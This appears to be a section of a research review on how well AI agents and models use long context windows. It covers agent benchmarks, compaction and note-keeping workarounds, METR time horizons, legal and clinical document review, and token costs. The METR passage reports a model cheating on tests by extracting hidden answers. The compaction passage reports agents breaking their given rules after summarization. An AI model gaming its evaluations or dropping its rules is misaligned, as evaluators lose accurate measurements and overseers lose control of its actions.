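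In many cases, the same request takes more work as the context grows. A student with more courses, for example, has more exams to enter. An agent that gets each entry right 98% of the time completes a list of five without error 90% of the time, but a list of 50 only 36% of the time. Because the score is all-or-nothing, part of the drop comes from the longer jobs. Users of agents face longer jobs and longer contexts together, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much of the drop comes from context length.

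Zeng and colleagues read the failed runs and describe four kinds of failure:

- Agents combined evidence badly. In the exam task, one used the course announcements and ignored the emails.
- They lost track of instructions. The request told one agent to keep a file's column names, but it never opened the file and made up its own.
- They stopped looking too early. One fetched the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200, found none that matched, and ended the task.
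- They garbled facts they had already found. One read a vibration value of 1.61 for a machine and later recorded it as 2.46.

The third kind doesn't occur in tests that give the model the whole text at once. Beyond about 96,000 tokens, most agents stopped making more tool calls, although there was more to read. The models that read more tool output tended to succeed more often.

### Fixing bugs with the right files supplied

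A model given all the relevant files at once should do well if finding the right text is the only difficulty. Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, using 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults with known repairs. They first ran models as agents that could only type commands, and GPT-5-nano fixed 31% of the faults, DeepSeek-R1 30% and Qwen3-32B 15%. These runs were short, mostly under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens.

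In one test, models received a 64,000-token input containing every file that the correct repair changes, and had to write the whole repair in one reply. Qwen3-Coder-30B succeeded in 7% of cases and GPT-5-nano in none. Many of the proposed repairs had wrong line numbers or tried to change files that did not exist.

Raju and colleagues conclude that agents succeed by breaking a job into short steps, and that models can use much less of their context windows than advertised. The first conclusion is well supported for these models. The second is weaker, because the agent test and the one-reply test differ in more than length. An agent can run the code, see an error and try again, whereas a model with one reply has to get even the line numbers right the first time. Raju and colleagues did not run the one-reply test with a short input, which would have separated the effect of length from the effect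 of having only one reply. They also found that an agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, but acknowledge that harder bugs may take longer.

All of these models date from 2025, and the two in the 64,000-token test are small. Commercial models have since improved a lot at long inputs. On the eight-needle test, with inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, OpenAI reports scores of 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 36.6% for GPT-5.4. By that test, almost all of Astra's window is usable, even if the standard is 90%. But choosing the right one of eight poems is much simpler than repairing a program, and the scores come from OpenAI, which sells the models.

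### What the workarounds recover and what they lose

Zeng and colleagues tried six ways of managing the context, each with 128,000 tokens of information accompanying the request. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. Each task counts for 1.3 percentage points, so differences of two or three points mean very little.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
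| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Delete old tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Delete old reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Compaction | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Tell the model how much room is left | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Let the model keep notes in files | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Let the model call tools from code | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

**Compaction.** By default, the evaluation software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarizes the context when it reaches 90% of the window, after warning the model to save what it needs.

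In the table, compaction made no measurable difference to the number of tasks completed. The Gemini and GPT-5.2 results are weak evidence, because compaction started at 200,000 tokens and their runs without it averaged only 101,000 and 141,000. DeepSeek's compaction started at 100,000 tokens. It let the agent keep working and process nearly eight times as many tokens per run, but DeepSeek completed only two more of the 75 tasks.

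A summary loses exact details, such as the wording of an error message (Vaughan, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Arrives*) or the reason an attempted repair failed (OpenAI). The losses add up when the software summarizes a summary. If each round keeps 90% of the details that will matter later, five rounds keep 59% of them and ten keep 35%.

Compaction can also remove the rules an agent was given. Vaughan reports a June 2026 study by Chen that ran 1,323 episodes with seven families of models. The agents never broke their rules while the full context was present, but did so in 30% of cases after compaction, and in 59% for some models. Chen's remedy is to copy the rules into a protected part of the context that the software never summarizes. This is simple, but someone has to know in advance which instructions count as rules.

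**Notes kept between windows.** In September 2026, OpenAI introduced another method in Codex with GPT-6 Astra. The model writes notes as it works and carries them from one window to the next, instead of repeatedly compressing the same summary. Earlier windows remain searchable, so the model can look up a requirement or test result that it left out of its notes. OpenAI first offered this as an experimental setting and said it would become the default for Astra within weeks. *Codex CLI v0.153.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar experimental mode that also shows the model how many tokens it has left so that it can pace itself.

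OpenAI gives no figures comparing notes with summaries. In the LOCA-bench table, notes raised Gemini's success rate by 9 points and GPT-5.2's by 5 but lowered DeepSeek's slightly, so their benefit seems to depend on how well the model uses them. Notes keep only what the model selected to write down. A searchable record helps with this only if the model detects that something is missing and searches for the right thing.

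**Several agents.** A main agent can hand parts of a job to other agents, each starting with an empty context window, and receive only their results. This keeps most of the reading out of the main agent's window. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says Astra was trained to divide work this way but may delegate less often than developers want.

On LOCA-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 26.7% of the tasks with Anthropic's agent software, which lets a main agent delegate work to helpers, and 34.0% without it. In some runs the main agent started many helpers without giving them the tools they needed. It then had to do the work itself in a window already full of their useless reports, and sometimes made up details. The difference is only about five tasks, and other features of the software may have contributed to it. A newer model may also delegate better. Delegation still limits the information each agent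 has, because a helper receives only what the main agent passes on and the main agent receives only the helper's report.

**Search on demand.** The agents in Raju's study largely looked up the code they needed and left the rest unread. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) supports this approach, since related but irrelevant code often drew models away from the real fault. In one case, a model wrote a small, correct repair when it saw only the faulty file, but began to redesign the program when it saw more code. Other bugs could be understood only with wider context, which a narrow search would have missed. The agent that stopped after 100 products also missed essential information because its search was too narrow.

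Calling tools from code takes the idea further and worked best in Zeng's tests. For instance, the model writes a short program that goes through every page of a product list and returns only the items that are low in stock. This raised success rates and shortened runs for every model. Claude's success rate reached 40.0% with the researchers' version and 49.3% with Anthropic's. But the model never sees the raw data, so it may not notice when its program handles an entry wrongly.

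Even with the best method, GPT-5.2 recovered only about a third of the performance it had lost between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, and Claude about a quarter.

### METR's measured task lengths

The length of tasks that agents can complete, as measured by METR, has kept rising despite these weaknesses. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with single steps.

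METR's 50% time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an agent succeeds at 50% of the time. The first five values below come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The sixth comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and the last from The Information via Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

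| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week |

Recent horizon estimates are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in the older test were 16 hours or longer, so the test could barely distinguish the best models. METR (2026) also corrected a mistake in its own statistics, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden answers. METR said it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

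*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's newest results on November 20, 2026. The new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Faisal puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

The two measures can diverge. GPT-5.2 had a horizon of about six hours, half that of Claude Opus 4.6, but completed only 21% of LOCA-bench tasks at 256,000 tokens. A likely reason is that a software project stores much of its history. The code is on disk and the tests show what still fails, so an agent that has forgotten something can often read it again. Effective context length limits how much an agent can consider at once, which is different from how long it can work.

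In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus suspects that much of the recent gain comes from tools and surrounding software rather than larger models. If he is right, the case for workarounds is stronger. But long-context scores also rose steeply in 2026, as the eight-needle results show. Better context windows may therefore explain part of the newest time horizons, and METR's series can't separate the two causes.

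### Whether this extends to weeks

Every time a window fills, the agent has to carry what matters into the next one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 50 steps for each hour of human work and that each step adds 5,000 tokens. A 40-hour task then produces 10 million tokens and fills ten million-token windows, with nine handovers between them. If one bad handover ruins the task and nothing else can go wrong, the handovers have to be this reliable:

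| Human time | Handovers | Reliability needed for 50% success | For 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 9 | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| 4 weeks | 39 | 98.2% | 99.4% |
| 50 weeks | 499 | 99.9% | 99.96% |

A short effective length makes this harder because the agent has to start a new window sooner. If it can use only 250,000 tokens reliably, a one-week task requires 39 handovers. If each handover succeeds 99% of the time, the agent's chance of finishing that task falls from 91% to 68%, and its chance of finishing a four-week task is 20%. This calculation ignores agents' ability to recover by rereading files, and it also ignores other causes of failure. Still, it is one reason to treat success on week-long tasks as limited evidence about tasks lasting several months.

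If METR's trend continues, the horizon would grow from one week to four in about seven months. Forecasters who extend the trend assume that handovers, among other things, will improve fast enough. That assumption has held so far for self-contained software tasks that a program can check, at a 50% success rate.

Agents do worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that extrapolations from benchmarks overstate these lengths 33-fold and 41-fold.

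Much of the gap may come from whose working time is measured. METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. At that rate, a 40-hour METR task would take such an expert about four hours, and OpenAI's agents succeed at tasks of that length 35 to 46% of the time. The two measures would then nearly agree at the 50% level, though not at 80%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

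The opposing view is that workarounds will not be enough, and that agents need either lasting memory or the ability to learn on the job by updating their parameters. The tenfold difference between an outsider and an insider is a good argument for this view. The insider is faster mainly because of months spent with the same code and colleagues, whereas an agent begins each window with whatever its notes contain. Notes can record facts, but a sense of which parts of a system are fragile is harder to write down. Lee points out that tasks in a real workplace are connected, that their goals change, and that people may disagree about whether the work is done. Such work depends heavily on remembering what happened before.

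But people also rely on written records, and a searchable archive can grow far beyond any window. Learning on the job would also be expensive to offer, because each customer's agent would need its own changes to the parameters, while today all users can share one copy. Some failures blamed on memory may have other causes. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither result obviously comes from forgetting. A lack of training in judgment would explain them just as well, since reinforcement learning works best on problems with checkable answers.

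A better test would give an agent a long series of related jobs in one organization, once with its accumulated notes and once without. If the notes made the twentieth job much quicker and more reliable, as experience does for a new employee, workarounds might be enough for weeks of work. If the notes hardly helped, the argument for continued learning would be much stronger. METR measures each task separately, so its time horizons can't settle this.

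## Reading whole document collections: law, medicine and research

The simplest way for a lawyer, doctor or researcher to use a million-token window is to put in every document and ask a question, without an agent. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models answered specific questions about long files fairly well, but when asked for everything that matters, they left out much of what an expert would include. Retrieval costs far less and often does as well when the answer is in one place, but it does worse when the answer depends on facts scattered across several documents. Many users can manage with much less than a million tokens, but they still have to check for omissions, even with a longer window.

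### Case files

*Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models on summarizing 100 civil rights lawsuits from their court documents. The case files came in five sizes, from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, with 20 cases at each size. The researchers used a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement, to compare the models' summaries with those of legal experts, who spend one to four hours on each. The prompt defined these items, so the models were told what to look for.

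The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a recall of 55.3%, so its summaries contained a little over half of the checklist facts in the experts' summaries. Its precision was 66.6%, so about two thirds of the facts it gave matched the experts'. Ten of the 12 models had precision at least 10 points higher than recall, and Dou and colleagues conclude that models omit important facts more often than they invent them. The models handled filing dates well but often missed rarer items such as settlements and related cases.

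Both figures probably make the models look worse than they are. A true fact that the expert chose to leave out counts against precision, and a fact that the model read but judged unimportant counts against recall. When software fed the files to models in pieces and had them update a list of checklist items after each piece, recall was 28 points higher on average than in the best models' summaries, so the models could recognize much of what they had left out. Some of the gain comes from the change of task, since a list doesn't have to be selective the way a summary does.

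Scores also fell with length for most models. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on the checklist.

| Model | Window | Files of 32,000 tokens | Files of 512,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million | 62.7 | about 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 57.9 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | 52.6 | 55.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 200,000 | 59.4 | 50.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 128,000 | 53.8 | 34.1 |

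Only Gemini and GPT-4.1 could read the largest files whole. For the other three, the researchers cut the end off each document, which explains much of Gemma's drop. GPT-5 did not decline, but it started lower. The files of different sizes also came from different cases, so the longest may have been harder for reasons other than length. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones do much better on the general long-input tests.

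### Single contracts

A single contract is much shorter than a case file. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 102 whole contracts, the longest about 301,000 characters, or roughly 75,000 tokens. For each of 41 kinds of clause, such as the renewal term, the model had to quote the relevant sentences or answer "no related clause". An answer counted as correct only if it covered all the text trained annotators had marked. About 30% of the questions had a relevant clause.

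The paper reports F1 and F2, a similar score that gives recall more weight. These two scores and the 30% share determine the table's second and last columns.

| Model | Clauses quoted in full | Answered "no related clause" when there was one | Quoted a clause when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 7% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 1% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 3% | 32% |
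| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 25% | 6% |

A wrong answer of "no related clause" is the worst of these mistakes for a lawyer, because nothing in it gives a reason to look again. Gemini almost never made this mistake, but it quoted text for about half of the questions that should have had no answer. Qwen, a small open model that a firm could run on its own computers to protect clients' secrets, rarely did that, but it wrongly answered "no related clause" for a quarter of the clauses. Most of GPT-4.1's failures were quotations that didn't cover the whole clause, and a lawyer who opens the contract at that point has a good chance of noticing.

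Public tests using longer legal documents are rare. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026), a study of open models for legal review, found no dataset for legal inference (deciding whether a document supports a statement) with documents longer than about 12,000 tokens.

### Patient records

AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, compared giving models a patient's whole record with giving them only retrieved passages. They used anonymized hospital notes of up to 131,000 tokens per patient and tested four open models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. The retrieval system searched by both words and meaning, then put the passages it found in date order. The table gives correctness scores for Qwen2.5-32B, which also graded the answers, on records of more than 8,000 tokens.

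| What the model received | Questions that span several hospital stays | Questions about a single note |
|---|---|---|
| The whole record | 62.5 | 50.3 |
| Retrieved passages, best setting | 73.5 | 60.5 |
| Only the notes known to be relevant | 74.2 | 51.9 |

Retrieval gained about 10 points in both columns. This somewhat overstates the gain, because the best number of passages differed between the two sets of questions and a hospital would have to choose one number in advance. On multiple-choice questions, the same model did better with the whole record than with retrieved passages, unless the software also supplied the full notes the passages came from.

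Using the whole record also worked better for questions about change over time, such as how a patient's condition differed between two visits. It gave the better answer on 54% of the 41 such questions, and retrieval did on 37%. For questions about a patient's status or discharge instructions, retrieval gave the better answer 62% of the time and the whole record 28%. These groups are small, but the pattern makes sense because a search for "kidney function" may return only two of five measurements and miss the trend.

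Hospitals will probably need retrieval in any case. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (2026) notes that patient records are often very long and have a complex structure, so the generally accepted method is to search the record first. If the search misses a note about an allergy, the model answers without that information.

### Research papers

In research, the evidence favors giving the model whole documents. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) gave a model 11 papers on language technology and asked about one of them, identified only by an author's surname or a few words of its title. They also tested two versions of a retrieval system that searched the same 11 papers. One returned only paragraphs, and the other included the paper's title and abstract with them. Scores run from 0 to 1.

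| Model | All 11 papers | Retrieved paragraphs | Retrieved, with titles and abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

A paragraph from a paper rarely mentions who wrote it, so a search for "the data used by Smith et al." can easily return the wrong paper's data. Keeping the titles and abstracts helped four of the five models. With retrieval, the models also declined to answer 24 to 40% of answerable questions, compared with 13 to 18% when they had all the papers. These results come from only 38 questions, but three open models also did better with whole papers on a set of 200 questions.

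Finding a fact in one of 11 papers is much simpler than research synthesis, which might require reconciling the results of a hundred. Dou and colleagues came somewhat closer to synthesis with medical literature reviews. Their agent, which searches and skims documents with six tools, extracted a 29-item checklist more accurately than models that read everything, and used at least 77% fewer tokens.

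### Answers scattered across documents

If a search finds each needed passage 80% of the time, it finds all four passages for a four-part question only 41% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues tested search on a collection of 609 news articles, using questions that each depend on two to four facts from different articles. The ten best passages from each search included at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions but every needed fact for only 19%.

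GPT-5 then answered 60% of the questions correctly from the retrieved passages, and 86% from whole articles. The comparison is unfair, as the researchers acknowledge, because in the whole-article version they had already picked out the right articles and added 20 others, for about 60,000 tokens in total. The full collection has 1.2 million tokens, too many for a million-token window, so a real user would also have to search before giving the model whole articles.

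A model may fail to use facts that are in its context window. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (March 2026), Dhara and Sheth kept the text around the answer fixed and added irrelevant passages in front of it. As the input grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 30.5% on questions that combine several facts, but only from 63.5% to 57.0% on questions answered by a single passage.

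These inputs are about 500 times shorter than a million tokens. The study also kept at most 256 tokens around each answer, which may have cut out other facts that a combined question needs. GPT-4.1 would then have been guessing from the start on some questions, and each added passage gave it more names to guess from. However, ten retrieved passages of 256 tokens also total about 2,500 tokens, so the result suggests that a search returning mostly irrelevant passages can do as much harm as a long input.

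The content of legal agreements is scattered in a more orderly way, because clauses refer to each other by number. In *Inject or Navigate?*, Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that sells this kind of retrieval, compared retrieval with giving a model the whole collection, using six agreements totaling 163,000 tokens. On 18 questions about the documents, a second model judged the two methods' answers equally good 16 times and preferred the whole-collection answer twice. Both of those questions involved provisions that draw on several cross-referenced clauses. When the system instead gave a model an index that recorded the cross-references, and fetched every clause that a selected clause referred to, the answers were judged equally good on all 18 questions.

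A tie means the two answers were equally right or equally wrong. In an earlier test with different questions, Hany and colleagues did not allow ties, and the judge preferred the answer based on the whole collection in 10 of 15 cases, which could be chance. The evidence that good retrieval works as well on legal questions as giving the model the whole collection is therefore encouraging but limited.

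### Noticing what is missing

Lawyers often need to confirm that a contract has no liability cap, and doctors that nobody ordered a test. Retrieval is badly suited to this, because an empty result may mean either that the clause or order doesn't exist or that the search failed. The high refusal rates in Banerjee's experiment show how often the search can fail.

A model may answer wrongly even when it has the whole document. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models can identify text that someone has removed. They did poorly, and did worse when less text was missing. Marking the gaps with placeholders improved the results substantially, which fits the explanation that attention works by giving weight to tokens, and a missing passage has no tokens. Models also had trouble recognizing absence in the contract results, where even GPT-4.1 quoted a clause for a fifth of the questions that had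 no answer.

Only three or four of the hospital questions in each analysis concerned absent information, too few to compare the methods. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) tested four small models with full, recent, retrieved and mixed histories. Mixed histories were generally among the most accurate, but models that answered well when the evidence was present did not reliably decline to answer when it was missing.

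A checklist helps, but only with gaps that someone thought to list. It replaces the question "what is missing?" with narrow questions that must each be answered, much as a placeholder marks a gap.

### Missing 25 clauses or 100

Suppose that a company's lawyers upload a million tokens of contracts before a purchase. The collection has 10,000 passages, of which 500 contain a clause that matters, and five of those could stop the deal. Four in ten passages the system flags are irrelevant. All of these numbers are assumptions, as are the two accuracy rates in the table and the idea that the system misses clauses at random.

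| | Finds 95% | Finds 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant clauses missed | 25 | 100 |
| Chance of finding all five critical clauses | 77% | 33% |
| Passages flagged for lawyers to check | 792 | 667 |
| Time to check them, at two minutes each | 26 hours | 22 hours |
| Chance that 300 random unflagged passages include no missed clause | 44% | 4% |

The worse system gives reviewers less to check, so it looks more efficient. Reviewers who check only the passages it flagged will never find the 100 clauses it missed. Reading the whole collection of about 700,000 words would take one person about 47 hours at 250 words a minute, and the system was supposed to replace that work.

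Checking a random sample of the unflagged passages takes much less time. Reading 300 takes about an hour and a half and would almost certainly reveal that the 80% system had missed some, but it can't prove that the 95% system has found everything.

Running a second model over the same documents helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent, because different models make some of the same errors. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a test in which six models had to recover a masked clause in each of 119 recent contracts. They succeeded 87% of the time, but all six failed on the same five contracts. With independent errors, the expected number of such contracts would have been far below one.

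Human review is also an imperfect standard. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalyzed a review of 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. The junior lawyers on the first pass had rejected 34% of the documents that an expert considered relevant. Much of this was disagreement about what counts as relevant, not carelessness. Experts also disagree with themselves when they review the same documents twice. A system that finds 80% of the relevant documents may therefore be no worse than the review it replaces, though a client may find its mistakes harder to accept.

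In the same case, an AI review tool found 88% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, but only 29% of those it selected were relevant, so lawyers would have to read about three and a half documents to find each relevant one. An older machine-learning method, trained on 2,000 documents that the junior lawyers had labeled, did about as well and ran in seconds on ordinary hardware. Cormack and Grossman helped to develop that method, so they are not neutral. Neither tool depends on a long context window, because the task is to sort documents one by one.

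### The price of reading everything

Hany and colleagues give the July 2026 price of their Claude model as $3.00 per million input tokens. Storing a text in the provider's cache costs $3.75 per million tokens, and rereading it from there costs $0.30. Assuming no surcharge for long inputs, and leaving out the cost of the answers and of building a search index, the prices are:

| Input | One question | 100 questions in one session |
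|---|---|---|
| A million tokens, sent anew each time | $3.00 | $300 |
| A million tokens, cached | $3.75 | $33.45 |
| 20,000 retrieved tokens | $0.06 | $6 |

Sending only the retrieved text is 50 times cheaper than sending the whole collection for one question, and five to six times cheaper over a long session. Once the cache is filled, sending the whole collection costs less only if it is smaller than ten times the retrieved text, or 200,000 tokens here. The cache also expires after five minutes without a question, so a lawyer who asks three questions today and two tomorrow pays to store the collection at least twice.

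The cost matters little for a single large deal. Liu and colleagues say senior lawyers often charge $2,000 to $3,000 an hour, so $300 buys less than ten minutes of their time. Reading the whole collection would be worth the money if it gave a noticeably better answer. For a service that handles 10,000 questions a day, the difference between $30,000 and $600 decides which method it uses.

Paying to fill the window is harder to justify if the model's effective length on the user's task is shorter than the window. If the effective length is 250,000 tokens, for example, the other 750,000 add $2.25 to each question and may make the answer less accurate. Retrieval systems would then stay in demand even if token prices kept falling, because they are useful partly for keeping irrelevant text away from the model.

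### Do professionals need the full window?

Many legal and medical tasks probably don't need very long context windows. The longest contract in Liu's test would fill less than a tenth of a million-token window. In *Generative Gap Filling*, accuracy was unrelated to contract length. This is some evidence that models can comfortably handle ordinary contracts, though knowing standard wording also helps with the task. When the researchers altered contracts to favor the opposite side, accuracy changed to about 60%. These results don't show how often lawyers or doctors need to ask about a whole collection, and public data on that seem scarce.

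Users can also plan around a limit that they know about. Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Room to Report*, describe a system built with a German law firm for checking a company's documents before a purchase. It never puts the whole collection into one window:

1. A model sorts each document into one of 72 types, and a lawyer can correct the choice.
2. The type determines a list of questions, such as which country's law governs the contract.
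3. The software splits long documents into overlapping pieces of several pages, and a model answers the questions for each piece separately.
4. Another model call merges the answers and resolves conflicts between them.
5. The model labels each answer as copied, inferred or not found, and the software checks that the quoted passage really appears in the document.
6. Lawyers review the answers before any of them goes into the report.

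The system reads every page in short inputs, so it has no search step that could miss one. It uses at least as many tokens as reading everything at once. An expert compared 41 of its answers with reference answers and found all of them correct, though a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%. Sorting a document into the wrong type could also cause an omission, because the system would then apply the wrong questions to it. GPT-5.4 with reasoning ranked the correct type first for 98% of documents in one test and 95% in another.

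This approach works best when each answer lies within one document. Hübers and colleagues plan to work on tracing ownership through a chain of transfers and matching amendments to the agreements they change. A model that could reliably use a whole collection at once would help most with tasks like these.
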